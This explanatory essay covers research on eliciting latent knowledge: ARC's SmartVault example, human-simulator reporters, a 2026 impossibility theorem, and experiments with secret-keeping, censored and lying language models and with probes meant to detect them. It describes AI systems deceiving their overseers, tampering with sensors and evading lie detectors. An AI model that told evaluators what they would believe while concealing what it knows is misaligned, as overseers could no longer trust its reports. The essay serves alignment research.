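# Eliciting Latent Knowledge as Oversight in Which the AI Reports Facts and Humans Supply the Values

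## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including things its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, posed the problem in a December 2021 report. The knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it without revealing it in the output people see. For example, a model that predicts security footage may have to work out that a thief will cover the lens, but it outputs only the footage.

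ARC's report also proposes how to divide the work between the model and people once the problem is solved. The model would answer factual questions, such as "is the diamond still there?", and people would judge whether the outcome is good. The hardest questions about what people want could be left to wiser people in the future, with the AI keeping people safe in the meantime.

### The SmartVault

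*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses one toy example throughout, an imaginary building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many sensors and actuators (devices that move, lock or switch things). These combine in too many ways for a person to operate them well, so the designers give the controls to an AI. At the center of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show next if the vault took those actions. People judge how good predicted footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage should look good to people.

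Some of those sequences protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage looks just as good. Once the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, people judge both kinds the same, so the search does not favor plans that keep the diamond.

Adding more cameras, or cameras that watch other cameras, would help. Christiano and colleagues favor adding them but will not rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous and unstable for people to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

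Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor. It correctly forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the thief had left with it, so it must somewhere have computed the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about it. They have no formal definition of knowledge and think they can work without one for now, because nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew in the failures they study. Their informal criteria include a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and explains why the model predicts as well as it does. The facts are ordinary ones that people understand, such as whether a camera shows what is happening in a room.

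### Two reporters that pass the same training

ARC's first idea is to attach a question-answering part, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it answers in human language. Its training examples come from easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, its attempts at tampering are crude, and people who see the video and the actions can be confident about what happened. A reporter that answers correctly in these cases might continue to do so when a strong AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they then describe how it could fail.

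Suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The net can be used to calculate how probable each value of a variable is given some evidence. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator is a reporter that computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.

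A human simulator instead takes only the video and the actions, the evidence a person would have, and infers from them the answer that person would give. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has worked out about the room. Here is how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the footage is genuine | Yes | Yes |
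| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| The diamond goes and the camera shows a flawless false image of it | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can supply training examples, because in the third the people writing the labels would get the answer wrong. Both reporters therefore score perfectly in training, so the data don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower its error, toward either one. The reporters differ only in cases where people are deceived, which are also the only cases where people need the reporter.

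At best, a direct translator gets the same reward as a human simulator. When human labelers make mistakes, training rewards the simulator for reproducing them and penalizes the translator for answering correctly.

### Why ARC asks for a method that works in the worst case

Ordinary training might produce the direct translator anyway, but ARC does not want to rely on that. Its research is structured as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which the method yields a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. The builder has to start again if the breaker's story is coherent, even if the breaker has not shown that such a world is likely.

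Christiano and colleagues devote several rounds to improving the training data. The builder first suggests that a human operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then write the labels, since the operator knows what the trick was. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to make the best inference possible within human concepts. It would then detect any trick a person could devise but miss one that exploits a fact about transistors no human knows. The builder responds by having AI assistants teach people more science. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than science needs, so the predictor would still understand things that humans don't, even with help. Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and the breaker objects that this model may contain nothing that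 corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". ARC calls the problem of finding human concepts inside a model that divides up the world differently "ontology identification", and treats it as a crucial part of ELK.

The other family of proposals keeps the training data the same and adds a penalty that should favor the translator, such as one on slow computation or on answers that contradict each other. Christiano and colleagues think some of these penalties give the translator a real advantage, but the breaker found a counterexample to each one.

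They set such a demanding standard because they fear that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work well up to about human level and then fail quickly, with little warning and little time to find another. They also expect the worst case to be easier to work on, because testing an idea on paper against a simple imagined predictor takes far less time than running an experiment. The method must also add little computation, so the model with a reporter should take about as much to train and run as the model without one.

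According to ARC, people who expect alignment to go well tend to hold one of two beliefs. Some think a model that answers easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly. Others think developers can get by with weaker systems, whose work people can still check piece by piece, until those systems help find something better. Both beliefs could be true, but ARC objects that they are hopes about how particular networks will turn out.

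In 2021 Paul Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then ran a public contest in January and February 2022. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that for every training strategy so far, ARC could describe a case in which it fails. The contest drew 197 proposals by ARC's count and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, but it produced no solution. Experimental work began in the same period. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found, without labels, directions in a language model's internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell predicted the truth of a model's claims from its internal states, even where the text was misleading. These results made it believable that a model can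 contain knowledge its output does not show, though they came from cases where people already had the answers.

### What the 2026 theorem rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves the tie between the two reporters as a theorem. The paper describes the world as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for the reward. Some variable *Y* is hidden from the people who give feedback. For example, they may have only a table of temperature, rainfall and wind, and not know whether the sun was shining. The agent answers a question about *Y*, and an evaluator decides whether to reward the answer.

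An honest answer, by their definition, is the agent's own best guess:

*the value y for which Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) is highest, by the agent's model of the world.*

The evaluator cannot look into that model, or at *Y* itself in the hard cases. The best it can do is to reward agreement with its own best guess:

*the value y for which Pr(Y = y | what the evaluator observes) is highest.*

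In training, the evaluator's guess is always correct, so an honest agent and an agent that matches the evaluator behave identically. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no errors on the training examples. On those examples, "Is the code correct?" and "Would this engineer call it correct?" always have the same answer. The answers differ when somebody submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator errs in even one situation outside the training set, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce the agent that matches the evaluator, which they call an evaluation simulator. This is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

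A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, then every agent that is optimal across all changes of circumstance must be an evaluation simulator. The proof needs further conditions: one decision, one reward, and an answer that affects the world only through the reward. Random mistakes are less harmful because they have no pattern to learn. This result may be more worrying than the first for anyone who trains models on human ratings, since human error is often systematic.

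The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce a simulator but doesn't estimate how often, so it would still apply to a method that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. It also assumes that feedback depends only on the agent's behavior, that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that a question always picks out one of those variables unambiguously, and that the training strategy has no preference among agents that perform equally well. Assuming shared variables sets aside the ontology problem, which ARC regards as crucial. Relaxing that assumption would presumably make the problem harder for the developers, but the assumptions about feedback and preference suggest possible solutions. A penalty that favors the translator, of the kind ARC looked for, would give the training strategy a preference among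 equally capable agents. So would a tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, if the honest reporter happens to be simpler. Feedback could also draw on the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read what a network is computing.

One small experiment tries to separate honest reporting from pleasing the evaluator by telling the model who is judging it. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to check one-digit additions that a user had supposedly worked out. They deliberately rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong sums, and the reward grew with the imaginary evaluator's suggestibility until agreement earned more than a correction. Each training prompt included a label stating that suggestibility.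 After training, they told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a value that never appeared in training. The model agreed with 21.6 percent of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained on the same rewards without the labels. In six of nine training runs, the model learned to use the label, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before. The sums are also trivially easy to check, so it remains open whether describing an ideal evaluator would draw out facts that no actual evaluator has been able to confirm.

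### Experiments with a known secret

To test whether a method reveals hidden knowledge, an experimenter must already know the hidden fact, so experimenters usually plant it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret and deny having it. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction but won't reveal what it was. The third acts as though it knows the user's gender, for example when giving health advice, but claims not to know when asked. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, then tries to guess the secret from a transcript and whatever an elicitation technique has found.

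The experimenters got the best results by writing the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. With this technique, or a variant in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. It did poorly on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word, but asking for the word in another language helped. Techniques that read the model's internal activity also beat guessing from the transcript alone on most tests, though by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the margin was smaller because a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the internal activity.

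They also report a correction that matters for anyone hoping to get around the 2026 theorem by examining a model's internals. In an earlier draft, they had trained two of the model families on the secret alone. This filled the models' internal activity with the secret and made the internal methods look much better than they should have for the secret-word models. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed the artifact. A planted secret can be easier to find than one a model picked up in ordinary training, and it is hard to say by how much.

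*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that already conceal knowledge, so the researchers did not need to plant any. Chinese developers train their open models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and the models often make false statements about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions on such topics and used an uncensored model of similar ability to compile more than 1,500 true facts as an answer key. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model's answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

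Before any added training, the smaller of their two main models revealed 26 percent of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, none of them about China, it revealed 73 percent. The training data contained none of the facts, so the model must have held them already. But "honesty" may not be quite the right word for what the training produced, because filling the larger model's prompt with unrelated conversations had some of the same effect, and further training on ordinary chat data also raised truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the best techniques damage the model's ability to hide information. No technique removed every falsehood. Asking a censored model to grade its own answer, presented as another model's, worked nearly as well as asking the uncensored one.

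This is somewhat encouraging for ELK, because general honesty training carried over to a subject it didn't cover, which is the kind of generalization ARC's first idea needs. But the models had learned the censored facts from human writing, in human concepts, whereas the SmartVault problem concerns a fact that no human has written down.

The least encouraging results come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study of lie detectors for language models from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers first questioned whether the models used to test such detectors were lying at all. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the phrase as a reflex. They surveyed seven existing families of models trained to deceive and, in most of them, found little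 evidence that the model believed anything contrary to its output. So they trained 13 of their own, all based on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of these writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors. One is a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning, another uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, and two are probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal activity. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. When ordinary models were told to lie, the three detectors that don't use the written reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the same three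 scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65. The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage, because the experimenters had used that same reasoning to verify that the hidden beliefs existed. They acknowledge that the problem is circular and hard to escape, since proving that a test model holds a hidden belief requires already having some way to detect it. They judge confident claims about what a model believes to be well beyond current methods, though a detector could still be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

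A reporter that went wrong would have done so in training, so the low scores are the relevant ones. Another difficulty is that lie detectors look for a sign that accompanies lying. A human simulator computes and outputs what a person would conclude, and it is not obvious that anything in its computation would mark the answer as a lie. ARC framed its questions around the diamond and the camera and left aside whether the model is being deceptive, so even a perfect lie detector might be the wrong tool for the SmartVault.

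Results on probes were still changing in the autumn of 2026. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) tests several probe designs on eight models that deny having a hidden goal. One of the models pursues its goal only when it serves enterprise customers. In that setting, one probe scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 99.7 percent of the time. With free-tier users the same model has no hidden goal, so its denials are true, and a probe that responded only to lying should have scored near 50 percent, but this one scored 74.5 percent. The probe may therefore be responding partly to the subject of the question.

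## Which questions the model is asked to answer

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation, so ARC does not need a reporter that can answer every question. A question qualifies if the people asking already understand it and the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening in the world. "Is the diamond still in the room?" meets both conditions. The model does not have to explain new concepts or rule on borderline uses of a word. People may even have no way of asking about some important events.

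The breaker in ARC's game can count a wrong answer as a failure only if it meets several conditions. The question must plainly refer to something in the outside world, and the reporter's answer must be very different from the right one. That thing must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must also be able to predict how people would use the relevant words in hypothetical cases, so that a misunderstanding of the words can't explain the wrong answer.

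Christiano and colleagues place questions about how good an action's consequences are far beyond narrow elicitation, although asking them would be the obvious way to steer an AI with honest answers. Replying to a reader, Christiano wrote that ELK never tries to answer questions of the form "how good is this outcome?" One reason is that judging the distant future may take concepts that nobody has yet. For example, people may have to think much more clearly before they can decide whether some alien form of life matters morally, in which case a model could not give them the answer in terms they already understand.

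Christiano and colleagues still see a good chance that narrow answers are enough for deploying powerful AI safely, since the hard questions of value can wait as long as people are safe. They argue that when the world is going well, it is obvious whether people are alive, healthy and happy. If that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong, so the model doesn't have to answer correctly in the unclear cases. Whether "healthy" is a purely factual word is a separate difficulty. They would start with narrow questions in any case, and they advise against rejecting a method just because it could not handle more ambitious ones.

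### Why the people on camera look safe

Suppose a powerful AI has taken charge of people's safety, and the cameras show them living the kind of lives they want. The overseers have a simple story about why. The AI met people's needs and protected them, they went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded it. A story of this kind, about why things look as they do, is a causal history. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same pictures:

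- The data do not come from the camera, or the camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a person.
- The figures in front of the camera are machines in human shape.
- They are human, but they are actors whom someone has trained to look happy.
- They are the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

In all of these, the moving pictures could show almost anything, and they show a person going about an ordinary day only because somebody worked to make them look normal. A real person has an ordinary day without anyone arranging how it looks.

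The model has to report whether the ordinary explanation for what the overseers see is true, but if it is false, the model does not have to say what really happened. Suppose someone kidnapped a woman and put a double in her place, and the overseers ask why the woman on camera looks the same as yesterday. The model may answer that it happened by chance, or that the cause is beyond their understanding. From either answer, the overseers can conclude that the ordinary explanation is false and reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked. The model must answer that she is the same person and that people change little in a day when that is true, and only then. A model that attributed everything to chance would never give anyone a false sense of safety, but it would be useless for choosing a plan.

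### ARC's borderline cases

Christiano and colleagues think researchers should mostly ignore borderline cases for now, since every known method fails on clear ones. They discuss four examples of borderline cases.

In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain changed the electrical field in one of his neurons. If someone asks why Bob said 7, the model may answer "randomness", because people expected no other explanation. ARC treats the chemistry of the machines like the detailed chemistry of neurons, which people don't understand either. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people do have an explanation, that Bob knows the answer and tends to answer honestly. That explanation refers to a real process in his brain, even if nobody knows how the process works. If someone has replaced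 that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes him say it, the model would be plainly wrong to report that Bob learned it in school.

The model therefore has to reveal that something is wrong only when the machines make a human explanation false. It would not report machines that influenced only choices people regard as arbitrary, and ARC hopes to deal with that kind of influence by other means.

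In the second case, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, and nobody has touched it, the AI should still answer yes, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If somebody secretly swapped it for a lookalike at 7:05, the chair would look the same only because that person picked a good match, and the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair has been there all along and nothing has happened to it.

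The same holds if somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, philosophers have long debated whether a ship remains the same ship once people have replaced every part of it. ARC cares about why the ship looks the same and cares little about whether it is the same ship. It looks the same because people who repair ships tend to choose similar parts.

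In the third case, the overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. The model does not have to teach them about germs. If ten people get sick at a party, and miasma is the only way the overseers explain such a cluster, the model should say that miasma was present, because the pattern they use the word for has a real cause. If a bioterrorist instead looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the model should not say that miasma was present, because the pattern's usual cause is missing.

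Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here because the overseers' theory is partly wrong. They would not accept a story about miasma as proof that a method had failed, and they consider the right answer a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. Friedl and colleagues raise the same difficulty among the limits of their theorem. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world, and suggest that this may make ELK hard even to define for advanced AI. ARC suggests finding the real thing that people's word was tracking and reporting on that. This works for the party, but less well where the human theory is further from the truth. If the guests had caught the flu from a shared door handle, "was the air bad?" would have no good answer.

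In the last case, an AI builds a strawberry from scratch on a plate. "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer, because it is not settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. ARC would have people ask why the object is as it is, and then ask the same about each cause in turn, rather than ask the model to settle the definition. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. "Strawberry plant" is just as hard to define, and the AI may have built one of those too, with the correct DNA. But the chain continues back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and that plant is unambiguously a strawberry plant. The strawberry on the plate did not grow on a plant, so the model would have to answer the first question by saying that the atoms came together at random, or that something beyond the questioner's understanding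 happened. Either answer distinguishes it from a strawberry that somebody picked.

Tracing causes in this way is meant to spare people from having to define terms such as "strawberry" or "human." Overseers can ask whether the figure on camera is there because yesterday's person went on living, and trace that person back to someone who was alive before the AI acted. If they relied on a classifier trained to recognize which patterns of atoms are strawberries or humans, a powerful search for plans might find strange objects that the classifier wrongly accepts. Christiano and colleagues hope to use causal histories in a similar way to check that people's own reflection is working correctly.

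### A test for the normal reason

About a year after the report, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a plan to turn this idea into a procedure. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. They would then look for an explanation in the predictor's internal workings for why it predicts such consistent images of a diamond. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, they would test whether the same explanation applies.

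The normal explanation for the diamond appearing on camera might be that the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the arrangement is not stable, so this explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to change it, but the swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave the structure unchanged. A classifier that looked only at the atoms could not tell such a copy from the original. ARC even finds it plausible to define "not stealing the diamond" as any action after which the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason.

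In practice there may be many normal reasons, and a little tampering may have slipped into the training cases. ARC's simplest version assumes *N* separate reasons why the diamond appears safe, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Nobody knows which of them are bad, but people are confident that the bad ones make up at most a small share, ε, of the total. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if

*the probabilities of the reasons in the set add up to at least (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + pₙ).*

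For each new case, the procedure looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least. If that set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe, the procedure flags the case.

Suppose the diamond appeared safe in training for three reasons. In 90 percent of cases nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9 percent a defense stopped the thief, and in 0.1 percent a thief tampered with the sensors. Let ε be 0.2 percent, so that a plausibly good set must explain at least 99.8 percent of the cases. A set that leaves out tampering still explains 99.9 percent, so the procedure flags tampering. A set that leaves out defenses explains too little, so the procedure does not flag a successful defense. But if thieves were so rare in training that defenses also accounted for only 0.1 percent of cases, a set could leave out both and still explain 99.8 percent, and the procedure would flag successful defenses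 along with tampering.

ARC considers false alarms of this kind a severe problem, because they would stop an AI from protecting the diamond in new ways. One possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and look for the common cause of their readings. On a quiet night, that cause is the diamond being safe, and the same is true after a new defense has worked. If a thief fakes both readings, the common cause is the thief's actions instead. The procedure could therefore accept the new defense and still flag the theft.

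ARC also proposed small tests. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules, with two sensors that detect live cells. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single moving pattern has traveled from one to the other. The procedure would have to identify cases where two separate patterns happen to reach the sensors 200 steps apart.

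None of this was a working method. ARC did not yet have an adequate account of what it means to explain a model's behavior, and it had mostly put the two-sensor remedy on hold until it had one. It also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

### Missing information and unsettled concepts

People can be unsure about an outcome because they lack information or because their concept does not settle the answer. Philosophers who study vagueness make a similar distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Roy Sorensen for the idea that most borderline cases are only relative, meaning that people cannot decide them by some particular method. For instance, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, though his mother could try to settle it by calculation. No investigation would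 help in an absolute borderline case, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him.

When ARC announced its report in a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Ramana Kumar asked whether ELK was supposed to solve cases where the diamond may be gone but the camera doesn't show it, or cases where the world has become so strange that people would have to think further to say what the right answer should be.

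Ajeya Cotra answered that ARC was setting aside unsettled concepts, but not cases where people can understand that the diamond is gone without understanding how it disappeared. If a robber stole it and hacked the camera with technology too complicated for anyone to follow, the model should still report that the diamond is gone.

Mark Xu was less sure that the two difficulties were separate. He wanted correct answers about the diamond no matter how alien the world becomes, partly because that may happen faster than people can make sense of it. In his view, narrow questions have a definite answer in every possible state of the world, and he suggested treating this as an empirical claim about diamonds. People would not need to deliberate further about the right answer, which is roughly the one they would give if the sensors were working as intended.

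Christiano thought the distinction was real and that ARC was working on missing information. He preferred to ask whether a particular property is ambiguous in a given state, rather than divide the world into states that people understand and states that they don't. People never know the full state of the world, and the predictor will nearly always forecast better than they can. Even when a situation is bewildering in most respects, it may be perfectly clear whether the diamond is there. Translating the predictor's model into human terms hides much that matters for prediction, and the hidden parts look like noise to people, perhaps very surprising noise. The translation can still preserve the fact that people normally describe as the diamond sitting there.

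Charlie Steiner, another reader, objected that what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world, so it is a mistake to treat sameness as a property of the diamond alone. He expected trouble if an AI's search selects for cases where the details of the human model matter. He did not object to a narrow approach that starts from judgments people are basically competent to make and elicits the knowledge relevant to them, but he worried about one that assumes people are competent in every judgment of interest until something goes wrong.

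Xu had said that it is never ambiguous whether a state contains a diamond, though it may be ambiguous whether people could detect the diamond from any set of observations. Kumar thought these were the same ambiguity, so one could not be present without the other. He added that this might depend on which observations count, because people cannot observe the world without acting on it, and some of the necessary actions may be impossible for them. To find out about the diamond, for example, they might first have to disable tiny machines that filter what they see.

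Christiano replied that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but that examples were easy to construct. One is a toy universe so simple that its designer knows exactly which features give rise to people's beliefs about diamonds. The designer can check whether those features are present in a given situation, even if the people inside have no way to find out.

This seems to answer Kumar, at least for toy universes. In Sorensen's terms, the diamond in such a universe is a relative borderline case, which the designer can decide but the inhabitants cannot. Steiner's objection is harder to dismiss, because someone still has to choose which features matter, and a plan might preserve most of them while changing one that people had never thought about.

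### Which cases the definition handles

Narrow elicitation is clearest where people have an ordinary explanation that is either true or plainly false, as with the stolen diamond, the double or the swapped chair. Asking about an object's causal history extends it to the strawberry and the atom-for-atom copy, where asking what the object is would not help. It also weakens Steiner's objection, because a plan that exploits the vagueness of "the same diamond" would usually have to do something odd to the diamond. The model could then report that the ordinary explanation is false without deciding what that phrase means.

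The definition works less well when the ordinary history is vague. Suppose a man loses part of his memory, and a surgeon restores it with an implant that holds what he used to know. When he next says "Paris", it is partly true that he learned it in school, so ARC's test has no clear result. The overseers could reject every plan that leads to such cases, but they would then reject some good medicine along with the tampering, much as ARC's procedure may flag a clever defense. This caution is acceptable only if the AI can always find a plan that keeps people safe in ways they already recognize. ARC's claim that ambiguity means something has already gone wrong depends on the same condition, which might not hold in a future with many beneficial changes to people's bodies and minds.

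## How human judgments are turned into a goal for the AI

An AI that answers narrow questions honestly still needs a rule for choosing between plans. It can report that the diamond survives under one plan and disappears under another, but most choices are less simple, and ARC does not want people to ask the AI how good an outcome is. Christiano and colleagues sketch a rule in an appendix on "indirect normativity", which means defining a goal as whatever a trusted process of reflection would conclude, without listing the values in advance. They build the rule from judgments that a person can make about a single day of her own life.

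They offer the rule to illustrate why narrow answers might be enough, and they don't claim that it is fully precise or even desirable. The rule also assumes that ELK has been solved. If the theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies, solving ELK will take more than rewarding a model for its behavior.

### Judging one day at a time

In the basic judgment, you compare two people you might be 24 hours from now. In ARC's example, one is the person you will be if the AI locks the door tonight, and the other is the person you will be if it doesn't. You decide which one you would rather trust as your delegate to make the next decision, and how strongly you prefer that person.

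To decide, you can look at predicted footage of both, ask the AI how each would answer various questions, and use ELK to check that they are as they appear. You then judge how much you like what has happened to each of them, without trying to work out the long-run consequences of trusting one or the other. For example, if one has eaten and the other has missed a meal, you will probably pick the one who has eaten.

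People would usually pick a version of themselves from the near future, because they trust people who are very similar to them. They could also pick somebody else, for instance if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely, or even a machine. Christiano and colleagues add that a person might want to think for longer before handing the decision to someone else, even if she suspects the other person will turn out to be wiser.

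In a world without chance, the full procedure would run as follows:

1. The AI considers many actions, each of which leads to a possible world with people in it. From all these people, today's person picks the one whose decisions she most trusts, called H₁.
2. H₁ picks the person she most trusts from the same set of worlds, called H₂.
3. H₂ picks H₃, and this continues for a long time, up to a last delegate called H_limit.
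4. The AI takes whichever action today H_limit would like best.

The AI predicts what each later delegate would say, because these delegates don't exist yet and most never will. The result can be no better than those predictions. Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to use shortcuts that predict some features of a world without working out the rest.

The chain is long because today's person cannot judge the distant future. Her delegates keep learning, and after enough steps one of them may understand that future well enough to judge it. By deferring to that delegate, today's person can give the AI a goal that covers things she doesn't yet understand.

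Christiano and colleagues suggest that two powerful AI systems could debate which of two candidates deserves more trust, so people would not have to think of every useful question themselves. Each system would have to back up its predictions with answers obtained through ELK. If the person forgot to ask about meals, the system arguing for the well-fed candidate would have a reason to bring them up.

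### An example with three plans

Suppose that on Monday morning an AI is considering three plans for a woman called Nora. Nora scores each version of herself that could exist on Tuesday out of 100, based on how much she would trust that version.

| Plan | How Nora looks on Tuesday | The AI's answer when she asks why | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well | She ate, slept and saw her sister | 100 |
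| B | Hungry and a little tired | The AI was busy with paid work and ordered no dinner | 90 |
| C | Well | "For reasons beyond your ken" | 0 |

On camera, plan C looks as good as plan A. Nora rejects it because the AI says the ordinary explanation for her looking well is false. But she has to check which question the AI was answering. If it confirms that she is alive, unharmed and the same person, and she only can't understand how it stops a burglar, she has no reason to reject the plan. Christiano and colleagues say that ELK should distinguish cases where people are safe for reasons nobody understands from cases where everyone has died and only appears to be alive on camera.

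Nora's first delegate is therefore the Tuesday self from plan A. The AI predicts which Wednesday self this delegate would choose. One candidate has eaten and has gone through her accounts with an adviser. Another missed dinner again, and a third looks well for reasons the delegate can't understand. The AI predicts that the delegate would pick the first. If the chain stops after this second hand-off, Wednesday's Nora is the last delegate, and the AI predicts how she would rate Monday's three plans.

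She may not agree with Monday's Nora. She has seen the accounts and knows that she will soon need money, which the paid work in plan B would have earned. Suppose she gives plan A 70, plan B 85 and plan C 0. The AI then carries out plan B, and Monday's Nora goes without dinner that night even though she had put plan A first.

Under the rule, Monday's judgment determines who decides, and the AI acts on the last delegate's opinion. Oddly, once the AI has carried out plan B, the two delegates who led to that choice will never exist. ARC deliberately separates the person who judges a world from the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making its judges easy to please.

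A more realistic version would make the result less extreme. Christiano and colleagues say in a note that every delegate should help rate what is happening in the world as well as choose a successor, so Monday's dislike of going hungry would count too. They don't say how to weigh it against the views of later delegates, and in this example the outcome depends on the weights. If Monday's scores also serve as ratings of the plans and are averaged equally with Wednesday's, plan B wins by 87.5 to 85. If Tuesday's Nora shares Monday's view and gets an equal say, plan A wins by 90 to about 88.

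In a case this simple, the AI could just have told Nora on Monday that she would need the money. The procedure is meant for considerations that nobody could quickly explain to her because they take years of learning to appreciate.

### What the procedure assumes

One of the four assumptions Christiano and colleagues state is that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, power and other resources that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. The assumption fails slightly in Nora's case, because dinner competes with paid work, though conflicts that small would do little harm. But if every plan that kept up with rival AIs put people in danger, the early delegates would have nobody good to choose.

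They also assume that people can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait. The AI would provide the basics, according to people's present moral views, and leave everything else until people have worked out what they want. Together, these two conditions are a version of what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that any plan an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence has a counterpart that would gain people a similar amount of flexible influence. Waiting also has drawbacks, which depend on how quickly the world is changing.

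The remaining assumptions are about competence. The AI must be able to reason about what people want and what they will say in the future, and the people taking part must be basically reasonable. Both must be capable of reasoning at least as complex as that in ARC's report. An AI that could deceive its overseers could presumably do this. It is less clear that people could, since the report is long and technical, and a delegate who is ill or frightened may reason much worse than usual. Help from a debate between AI systems would lower the standard for her, but she would still have to follow the debate.

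It is hard to believe that any AI could follow thousands of hand-offs between hypothetical people, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to know much about what people far along the chain will want. It can keep people safe, gain influence for them, and use that influence once they have decided what they want. To do this, it only has to understand that they would be unhappy to find themselves without power.

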